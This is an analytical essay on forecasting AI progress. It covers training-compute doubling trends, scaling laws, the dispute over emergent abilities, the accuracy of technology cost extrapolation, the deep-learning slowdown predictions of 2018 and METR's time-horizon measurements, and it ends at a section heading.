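Growth in the record slowed sharply soon after OpenAI published the trend. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have used nearly 600 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

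The trend broke well before Carey's earliest date, and nobody had come near the ceilings. Outside estimates collected by Sevilla and colleagues put the cost of GPT-3 at about $4.6 million, less than a four-thousandth of what Carey thought a company could afford. Something other than the spending limit in Carey's calculation stopped the trend between 2017 and 2020.

Sevilla and colleagues assembled data on 123 systems and found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months between 2012 and early 2022. The larger sample does not by itself explain the difference from OpenAI's figure. When they kept only the systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in December 2017, they still had 31, and the doubling time was 3.7 months.

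In their results, the doubling time from December 2017 onwards was 4.5 months, so growth over the whole decade looks slower than growth in either part of it. This is possible because the two fitted lines don't meet. The line for the early period ends at about 10²¹ operations, and the line for the later one starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, some 20 times lower. DeepMind's Go programs used far more computing power than everything else at the end of 2017, which pulled the end of the early line upwards. An unusually large value at the end of a series makes the trend steeper, but it has much less effect on the slope once later data put it in the middle.

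Sevilla and colleagues prefer to describe two trends, which they say OpenAI had mixed. In their account, the computing power used to train ordinary systems kept doubling about every six months, while a few companies with much larger budgets started a separate series in late 2015 that doubled every 9.9 months. This is plausible, but they picked the large systems by eye and chose a numerical cut-off afterwards, and the second series has only 16 members. Even without the large systems, the 20-fold drop only shrinks to about fivefold. Longer stretches of data do not seem to give a doubling time of 3.4 months.

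Even the highest point on OpenAI's chart, AlphaGo Zero, is now in doubt. Epoch AI lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 250 times less than Carey's figure. One possible reason for the gap is that AlphaGo Zero produced its own training data by playing millions of games against itself, and playing a game takes far more calculation than learning from it. With Epoch AI's figure, the doubling time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero becomes 5.8 months.

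Growth since then has been steadier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give about 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute, though the periods don't match exactly. As in 2018, most of the growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs.

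The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. This is a billion times AlexNet's compute, or 30 doublings in just under 13 years. On OpenAI's trend line, compute would have doubled 45 times in that period, reaching more than 30,000 times what Grok 4 used.

Companies publish less about their models than they did in 2018, and current estimates are rougher. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the two methods Amodei and Hernandez used and a third that infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores when the developer is secretive. The least certain estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of 31. An error of up to that size in Grok 4's figure would put the average doubling time since AlexNet between 4.4 and 6.1 months, still well above 3.4.

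Brockman's five years ended in June 2023. The largest known model by then was GPT-4, which took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. By OpenAI's way of counting, that is about 130 times the figure for AlphaGo Zero, whereas the trend of doubling every 3.4 months implied more than 500,000 times.

Private companies have put more into AI hardware than the $20 billion Carey guessed. A single data centre that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic has capital costs of $35 billion, and Epoch AI reports that the industry's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, five times what Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment. This money pays for buildings and chips that handle many training runs and a great many users, so no single run has cost anything like that much. The slower rise in costs has also allowed the trend to continue for longer. At 3.5-fold a year, costs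 take six years to rise from $10 million to $20 billion and eight to reach $200 billion.

### How the slope moves the dates

The difference between a doubling time of 3.4 months and one of 5.7 months has a large effect on predicted dates. Suppose someone in October 2017 believed an ability would need 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A thousandfold increase is just under ten doublings, so the wait would be about ten times the doubling time.

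| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time for a thousandfold rise | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2012 to 2017 | 34 months | August 2020 |
| 5.2 months | Epoch AI, language models since 2020 | 52 months | February 2022 |
| 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 57 months | July 2022 |
| 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues, largest systems | 99 months | January 2026 |
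| 24 months | Moore's law | 20 years | September 2037 |

The first known model to pass that mark was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, two and a half years later than the 5.7-month line implies. That line describes the whole period well, but its starting point here was AlphaGo Zero, which by OpenAI's count used so much computing power for its time that the rest of the field needed years to catch up. A forecaster who extends a trend needs both the right slope and a starting value that lies on the trend, and in 2018 the most famous system on the chart was a poor choice.

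### What compute buys

Even a forecaster who got both right would have predicted only the number of calculations used in training. OpenAI noted in its analysis that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas, but that researchers were still making important breakthroughs with modest amounts of it.

OpenAI's own chart includes an example in DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, which used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet although it came out more than a year later. The Transformer is a more important example. According to Epoch AI, the largest version that Google described in June 2017 took 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to train. This is less than ResNet used in 2015, and about 20,000 times less than OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, which appeared four months after the Transformer. Anyone who used the trend line to identify the most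 important result of 2017 would have chosen AlphaGo Zero over the Transformer.

Later results support this. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, yet many people found it disappointing, as the AI news site Transformer recounts in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Meanwhile, progress had sped up for a different reason. In September 2024, OpenAI had released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have since gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. Training compute was growing about fivefold a year both before and after the change, so no one could have predicted the change from that growth rate.

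## Thresholds: how steady growth produces sudden abilities

Each doubling of training compute lowers a language model's loss by a small, fairly regular amount. Benchmark scores often rise less steadily. A score can stay near zero, or at the level of guessing, through many doublings and then climb most of the way to the top within a few more. The fast climb comes when models pass a threshold, which is the level an underlying quantity must reach before a given ability appears or becomes useful.

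### Power laws before and after 2018

The best evidence available in 2018 came from the Chinese internet company Baidu. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took leading networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and trained them on slices of data that roughly doubled in size each time. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields the error fell as a power law:

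error = *α* × *m*^(−*β*)

where *m* is the number of training examples, and *α* and *β* are constants. Multiplying the data by a given factor always multiplies the error by the same factor, so the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

The lines were shallow, with most measured values of *β* between 0.07 and 0.35, below the 0.5 or 1 that theory had suggested. On ImageNet *β* was 0.309, so halving the error rate takes about nine times as many photographs. For models that predict the next word it was 0.0656, so halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much text. Better network designs moved the whole line down without making it steeper.

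In the same experiments, networks trained on fewer than about 25 photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories did no better than guessing. The loss is a finer measure than the error rate, but it was just as flat in this range, so tracking it would not have revealed any progress. Badly tuned networks could also get stuck at the guessing level even with plenty of data. A researcher who saw a flat line in 2018 might have had too little data, the wrong settings, or a method that would never work.

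What forecasters of the time did not yet have was a comparable law for model size and training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied one two years later. They trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that, given enough data, the loss depends on the number of weights *N* as follows:

*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

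The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a billion weights, 1.99 for 10 billion and 1.67 for 100 billion. Each doubling of the number of weights cuts the loss by 5%. The exponent for training compute is 0.050, so each doubling of compute cuts the loss by 3.4%. At that rate, the 18 doublings between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero would have cut a language model's loss by a little under half.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised growing models much faster than their training data, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) note that the 2022 study counted the weights that encode the vocabulary, which the 2020 study left out. The 2022 formula also includes a minimum, called the irreducible loss, because no model can fully predict what people will write next.

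The law is easy to miss even now. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found it in models with as few as 4 million weights, which train in under an hour on one GPU. But when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each model size, they couldn't see the law. With 64 combinations it was visible but extrapolated badly, and it was accurate only with 256.

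None of these formulas links a loss of 1.67 to anything a user would recognise as an ability.

### An answer that takes ten correct steps

Arithmetic explains part of the link between steady growth and sudden abilities. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then *p*¹⁰. Because the loss on a step is −ln *p*, this equals *e*^(−10 × loss per step).

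| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Accuracy of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

When a model must get every step of a ten-step problem right, raising its accuracy on each step from 50% to 51% adds only 0.02 percentage points to its score for whole answers, while raising it from 95% to 96% adds more than six.

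The model in the first row gets half its steps right, but on a test of 100 such questions it would score zero about nine times out of ten. That is the same score as a model that had learned nothing.

Longer tasks have higher thresholds. To solve half of its tasks, a model needs 93.3% accuracy per step if the tasks have ten steps and 99.3% if they have a hundred. At 99% per step, it solves 90% of the ten-step tasks but only 37% of the hundred-step ones. Smooth improvement in accuracy per step can therefore look like a series of separate new abilities, starting with the short tasks.

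Real steps depend on one another and vary in difficulty, and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake. The calculation proves that a sudden rise can happen without a sudden cause, but it doesn't rule out a sudden cause in any particular case.

### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that large models combine predictable loss with unpredictable abilities. Their clearest example is three-digit addition. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. The loss is averaged over an enormous variety of text, of which three-digit sums are a tiny part,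 so a model can learn to add without visibly changing the average.

A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined the phenomenon. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper lists the training compute at which each ability first appeared. Eight-digit addition, by a model trained to write out its working, needed about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. A test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, needed 2.5 × 10²⁴. The difference is almost 15 doublings, or seven years at the doubling time of 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues measured.

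Word in Context also shows how experts can misread a lack of progress. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on the standard version of the test. Its developers suspected the network's design or the way they had trained it, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance with the same kind of design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much compute, so the original method had been adequate.

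Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) of Stanford University made the main challenge in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had catalogued on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. One gives credit only if the model's top choice is the correct option, and the other only if the output matches the right answer exactly.

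They then re-marked the same GPT-3 answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems by counting how many symbols needed changing to correct each one, and the jump turned into a steady improvement. They also kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, which showed that even the small models did better than chance. For LaMDA, a Google model family, they replaced the multiple-choice mark with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the right option, and the jumps disappeared. Finally, they made an ability appear to emerge suddenly in image networks. The networks improved smoothly at recognising single handwritten digits, but seemed to jump when success required getting several digits right in a row.

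The manufactured jump is the most convincing of these results, because a hidden change in the networks can't explain it. The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores anyway, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling among small models, even though their scores were flat. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise.

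The addition results can be checked against the ten-step formula. If a sum needs some number of independent correct steps, the loss per step is proportional to −ln(score). As the score rises from 8% to 80%, this loss falls by a factor of 11, however many steps there are. Over the same increase in size, from 13 billion to 175 billion weights, the law from Kaplan and colleagues implies that the overall loss falls by only 18%. All-or-nothing marking makes the improvement at addition look more abrupt than it was, but even with that effect removed, addition improved far faster than prediction in general, and someone who knew only the overall loss would not have expected it.

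There is also a practical reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, which is that users often care about the all-or-nothing score. Somebody adding up an invoice has no use for a total with four of five digits right, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Smoother scores are better for forecasting, but all-or-nothing scores show when a system becomes worth using. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best score arguably depends on human preferences, and they do not claim that real emergence is impossible.

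Newer evidence suggests that sudden abilities do occur. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance on certain tasks improves sharply only once a model's loss falls below a specific level, even on continuous scores.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined individual training runs of Pythia, a small public model. They used five sizes of the model, with ten copies of each size that differed only in their random starting weights. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability a model gave the right symbol, a continuous measure, stayed very small for much of the training and then shot up between two saved versions. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention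 patterns, which determine what parts of the text it draws on. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version from just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

The timing of these jumps varied from copy to copy. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, while all ten copies learned it at the two largest sizes. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Many small jumps at different times can still add up to a smooth overall loss curve.

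Chance can also distort a chart that compares model sizes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models of the same size trained on addition fell into two groups depending on the random seed, one that did well on longer sums and one that did poorly. By choosing which model to plot at each size, the researchers could produce a smooth curve or a sudden jump. A developer who can afford only one very large model cannot tell which group it came from.

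Critics and defenders of emergence are therefore partly arguing about different things. The way tests are scored explains much of why abilities seem to appear suddenly, but forecasters mostly need to predict when they will appear. A smoother score makes that possible only if someone picks the right one in advance and knows how it relates to the ability people want.

### Predicting task scores from smaller models

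Since 2025, several teams have tested how well developers can predict a large model's scores from smaller ones. The success rate depends heavily on what they try to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, followed no trend or were too noisy to use. Trends for the same task could also differ between teams. One test of common sense gave a clean trend in one team's experiments and an irregular one in another's, although both had trained models on the same body of text.

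Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results at Apple. They trained models with up to 17 billion weights and fitted a simple formula to each of 12 benchmarks:

−log(score) = *A* / *C*^*α*

where *C* is training compute, and *A* and *α* are constants for that benchmark. This is what the ten-step calculation gives if the loss per step follows a power law. The formula then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of two percentage points. The error was largest, at 5.6 points, for school mathematics problems. Estimating the loss first and converting it into a score gave errors about three times as large as going straight from compute to score.

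The method works only once scores have started to climb out of the flat phase. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy, and they report that extrapolation became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed from task to task. The method also doesn't predict far ahead, since a 6.7-fold increase is 2.7 doublings, or about 14 months at the current doubling time of 5.2 months. And the formula holds for only one mixture of training text. Models trained only on a general collection of web pages did no better than guessing in code and mathematics.

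*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the records of many public models. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. But a low average error can hide a missed jump, because a forecaster who predicts "still zero" every month will be right until the month the ability appears.

Whether a model's loss determines what it can do is uncertain. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their losses are equal, even if nobody can predict those abilities. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments in which models with almost identical losses differed substantially on tasks.

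The most direct attempt to time an ability comes from very small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied how Transformers learn to continue a repeated sequence. Before a network can do this, part of it normally learns to look at the previous symbol. Howe trained 30 copies of a two-layer network and found that this earlier change came about 975 training steps, or roughly 15% of the run, before the ability. Howe then used this gap to make a rule that predicts a 300-step range in which the ability should appear. Tested on two sets of ten networks not used to make the rule, it was right for all ten in one set and nine in the other.

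Howe then built an artificial language in which looking at the previous symbol was useful on its own. In ten networks that could not acquire the ability, the rule raised a false alarm every time. A combined rule, which also required early signs of the ability in the network's output, raised none. The forecasts were good, but they depended on knowing which ability was coming and how networks acquire it. Nobody knows that about fluent conversation or mathematical research.

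The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. It also describes a leap triggered by prompting rather than scale, in which models became sharply better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. Scores from the old prompts would not have shown that jump.

### Finer measurements for 2018

Forecasters in 2018 had several continuous measurements available, and some would probably have shown progress where the headline scores did not. The most obvious was the loss on ordinary text. Radford and colleagues had reported it for GPT, though such figures are hard to compare between models because they depend on how each model divides text into pieces.

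On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, researchers could have recorded how much probability a system gave to the correct option. Suppose that probability rises from 25% to 35% while a wrong option stays at 40%. The system has improved, but it still scores zero on that question.

The length of ordinary conversations was a finer measure of progress in the Alexa Prize than the 20-minute target. The median was 2 minutes 18 seconds. If conversations were equally likely to end in any minute, only about one in 400 would have reached 20 minutes. Doubling the median would have raised that share to 5%, and doubling it again would have raised it to 22%. This model is rough, since people also end conversations for reasons unrelated to the socialbot, but it shows how a socialbot could have improved a great deal while still having very few 20-minute conversations.

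All of these would have helped people tell slow progress from none. But nobody could have used them to work out how low the loss had to go before a system could hold a conversation. The only way to learn that was to compare losses and conversations across models, including some that could already converse. Amazon had written down a target, but for most abilities nobody had settled how many mistakes users would tolerate. That tolerance affects how low the loss must go. In the ten-step example, going from 35% of answers right to 90% takes a tenfold cut in the loss per step.

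Combining many benchmarks gives a better ruler, but it runs into the same difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that each score follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model scores 50%, and *a* is the steepness of the curve. The combined scale shows differences that single tests miss. For example, GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. On the combined scale, the best models have improved by a steady 0.55 units a year.

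But *D* is hard to estimate while every model is on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated it for the newest benchmarks. Suppose the best model scores 1%. If *a* is 1, the 50% mark is 4.6 units away, or more than eight years at the current pace. If *a* is 4, it is 1.15 units away, or about two years. A score of 1% fits both curves, and researchers can tell them apart only after some models' scores have started to rise.

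## How far an exponential trend can be extrapolated, and when it bends

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by extending a measured growth rate. Greg Brockman relied on it in 2018 when he told Congress to expect at least five more years of substantial growth in training compute, but growth in the record slowed almost immediately. One broken trend proves little about the method. A fair test would extend many trends by the same rule and compare the forecasts with what happened.

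### The costs of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran such a test on the costs of technologies ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to polyester fibre and Japanese beer. For each possible starting year, they used only the latest six years of data up to that point to forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

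Their model is a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, then

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + random shock

where *μ* is the average yearly change and the shocks have a standard deviation (a typical size) of *K*. The shocks are permanent. A bad year raises the starting point for all the years after it, whereas in the older approach of fitting a fixed line, costs tend to return to the line. The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

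The forecaster estimates the growth rate *μ* by averaging the yearly changes. The middle values cancel in that average, so the estimate depends only on the first and last values. An unusual last value therefore distorts both this estimate and the starting point of the forecast, as AlphaGo Zero did on OpenAI's chart.

If the forecaster has *m* past yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is

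variance = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. The two terms are equal when *τ* = *m*. For someone who forecasts five years ahead from five years of data, as Brockman did, half the variance would come from future shocks and half from error in the growth rate. At ten years ahead with the same data, error in the growth rate would account for two thirds of the variance.

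Solar panels make a good worked example. Their price had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years, with *K* = 0.15, and stood at 82 cents per watt in 2013. Extending the trend 17 years to 2030 gives a central forecast of 0.82 × *e*^(−1.7), or 15 cents. The variance is

0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.0225 × 25.8 = 0.58

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.76, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.1 in either direction.

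That range is too narrow. Across all their technologies, Farmer and Lafond found squared errors about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another. Correcting for this raises the standard deviation for solar panels in 2030 to 1.03, which corresponds to a factor of 2.8 in cost. The 95% range then runs from 2 cents to $1.18, and there is about a 5% chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013.

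The price forecast is useful, but its error looks much worse when converted to years. At 10% a year, a standard deviation of 1.03 equals ten years of average progress. An engineer who needed panels at 15 cents could give 2030 as the best guess and easily be off by a decade.

One might expect dates to be more precise for technologies that improve faster, since a given error in the level then takes less time to make up. But faster technologies were also noisier. The fitted relationship was roughly

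*K* = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

so for a fast-moving technology, one year's typical shock is worth about three quarters of a year's progress, whatever the rate. A five-year forecast from five years of data would then have a typical error of 0.76 × √10, or 2.4 years, even before the correction for runs of good and bad years. Rapid growth does much less for the precision of dates than the simple division suggests.

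Farmer and Lafond tested their method only on the 53 of the original 66 technologies (80%) that had improved at a statistically significant rate. The other 13 included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Selecting technologies using the whole record makes the method look slightly better than it is, because a forecaster in 1975 would not have known which ones would turn out to have a steady trend. Even for the 53, forecasts more than about a decade ahead tended to predict slightly faster progress than occurred.

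AI has no comparable collection of checked forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. AI scores also may not behave like prices, which have a natural unit and no maximum.

### Experience curves and expert forecasts

An older theory, which goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, holds that costs fall with practice rather than with time: the cost of a unit falls by a constant factor each time the total number ever produced doubles. This relationship is called the experience curve. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20% and cumulative production grows by 30% a year, the cost falls by about 8% a year.

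Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested both approaches on 51 products and technologies and found that experience curves did about as well as a plain time trend. The example above shows why. For most products, total production grows exponentially, so a constant percentage fall in cost per doubling of production is also a constant percentage fall per year, and the data cannot separate the two. Experience curves would have an advantage if production grew unevenly, because a forecaster could then see whether costs followed production or time.

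The comparison also favored experience curves somewhat, because Lafond and colleagues assumed that the forecaster already knew future production. In practice, a forecaster has to predict production too.

AI forecasters also have to choose between extrapolating over time and extrapolating over compute. In the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found, loss falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of training compute, which is the same form as an experience curve. Predicting a date from it also requires a forecast of how fast compute will grow. As long as compute grows steadily, "2% better per month" and "3.4% better per doubling" may fit equally well, but their forecasts diverge once a change in companies' spending speeds up or slows that growth.

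Experts who know a technology well don't necessarily forecast better than either rule. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared earlier forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The ranges from statistical models contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. Nearly all the forecasts, by either method, underestimated progress.

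This is decent evidence for giving a measured trend more weight than an expert's sense that it must soon slow down. But it concerns the costs of products already on sale, so it is weak evidence about whether experts or trends are better at predicting something that does not exist yet.

### S-curves and ceilings

None of the 53 cost trends can continue forever, and neither can training compute. The usual picture of an exponential trend that runs into a limit is the S-curve, most often in the form of the logistic curve. For a quantity that starts at 1, with a ceiling *C* and an initial doubling time *d*, the formula is

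*y* = *C* / (1 + (*C* − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*d*))

While *y* is far below the ceiling, this is almost the same as 2^(*t*/*d*), the formula for unlimited growth. The table compares the two.

| Doubling times elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

After five doubling times, the quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 is only 3% below the one with no ceiling. With a ceiling of 300, it would be at 29.0, which is still only about 9% below. Anyone whose measurements are off by 10% therefore cannot tell whether growth will stop at ten times the present level or continue without limit.

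The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling it has used up. At 3% of the ceiling, growth is 3% slower than at the start, too little to notice in noisy data. At 25% it is a quarter slower, which careful measurement might pick up. But from there the curve takes only 1.6 of its original doubling times to reach the inflection point at half the ceiling, where the yearly gains start to shrink. With a doubling time of seven months, detecting the slowdown at 25% would give about 11 months' warning.

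Fitting an S-curve to early data is therefore a poor way to find the curve's ceiling. It is better to estimate the ceiling from other information, as epidemiologists do when they know the size of a population, or as Carey tried to do for the cost of training runs.

A ceiling may also apply to one method rather than the whole field. The world airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each of which levelled off before the next replaced it. Someone who fitted an S-curve to propeller aircraft could have predicted their limit correctly and still underestimated how fast people would eventually fly. Whether the whole sequence looks exponential depends on the next engine arriving in time, which can't be predicted from the old engine's data.

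### The slowdown forecasts of 2018

In 2018, two well-known critics argued that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was near its limits. Both based their argument on what the systems of the day could not do, and neither fitted a curve.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* in January. It lists ten limitations of deep learning and suggests that the method might be approaching a wall. According to Marcus, networks needed enormous numbers of examples where a person needs a few, and what they learned was shallow. One program that had mastered the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly. Networks also struggled with what a text implied but did not state, such as the difference between promising Mary to leave and promising to leave Mary. Nobody could explain the networks' answers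 or fully trust them. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but thought it would need help from other techniques, particularly ones that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

Some of these objections have held up. Language models still train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and researchers still understand only part of what happens inside them. Reliability is also still a problem. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), from the AI-testing non-profit METR, found that recent models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, often enough to distort the curves fitted to their scores.

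The objections about transfer and inference have held up much less well. Two years after Marcus wrote, GPT-3 could attempt a new language task from a few written examples, and later models routinely draw conclusions that a text leaves unstated. Marcus was partly right about the remedy, since many current systems write and run ordinary computer programs, which follow explicit rules. But the networks that write those programs were developed from the kind Marcus doubted, and most of their progress came from making them larger and training them differently.

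Filip Piekniewski, a researcher in computer vision, went further in a blog post of 28 May 2018 called *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way*. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse, as had happened twice before. His main evidence was OpenAI's compute chart, then 12 days old. Image recognition had stopped improving much at about 100 times AlexNet's compute. The highest points on the chart were game-playing programs, which could use so much computing power only because a simulated game supplies endless data. Piekniewski argued that outside games, more compute would help little without vastly more examples, and that the chart therefore showed deep learning scaled badly.

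Piekniewski also pointed to driverless cars. In March, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Tesla had missed its target of a self-driven trip across the United States by the end of 2017.

Piekniewski was right that driverless cars would be delayed. Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. He was also partly right about the compute chart, because the game-playing programs were outliers and the trend through them did not last.

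The argument about images was weaker, because an error rate already below 3% has almost no room to fall, even if the method can still improve. The claim about data failed within about two weeks, when OpenAI published GPT. Ordinary text turned out to be the large supply of examples that Piekniewski thought existed only in simulators, and the predicted AI winter did not come.

Piekniewski said that an AI winter, like a stock market crash, was almost certain to happen at some point, but that nobody could say when. Optimists who are sure of a breakthrough but cannot date it have the same problem. A forecast without a date can never be proven wrong, so it gives an investor or a laboratory very little to act on.

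Both critics described real faults in existing systems and inferred that the method itself was limited. That inference assumes that more compute, more data or a modest design change would not fix the faults. In 2018, nobody had the measurements to support or refute that assumption.

### METR's time horizon

By 2025 forecasters had a measure designed for this kind of argument. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. A time horizon of one hour does not mean that the model works for an hour, and it usually finishes much faster than a person would. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results:

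chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance of success is one half. Unlike a percentage score, *h* has no upper limit, so in principle we can use it to test whether growth is exponential.

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days. But the doubling time was shorter for recent models, at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

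| Model | Released | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 719 min |

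### The plateau forecast of February 2026

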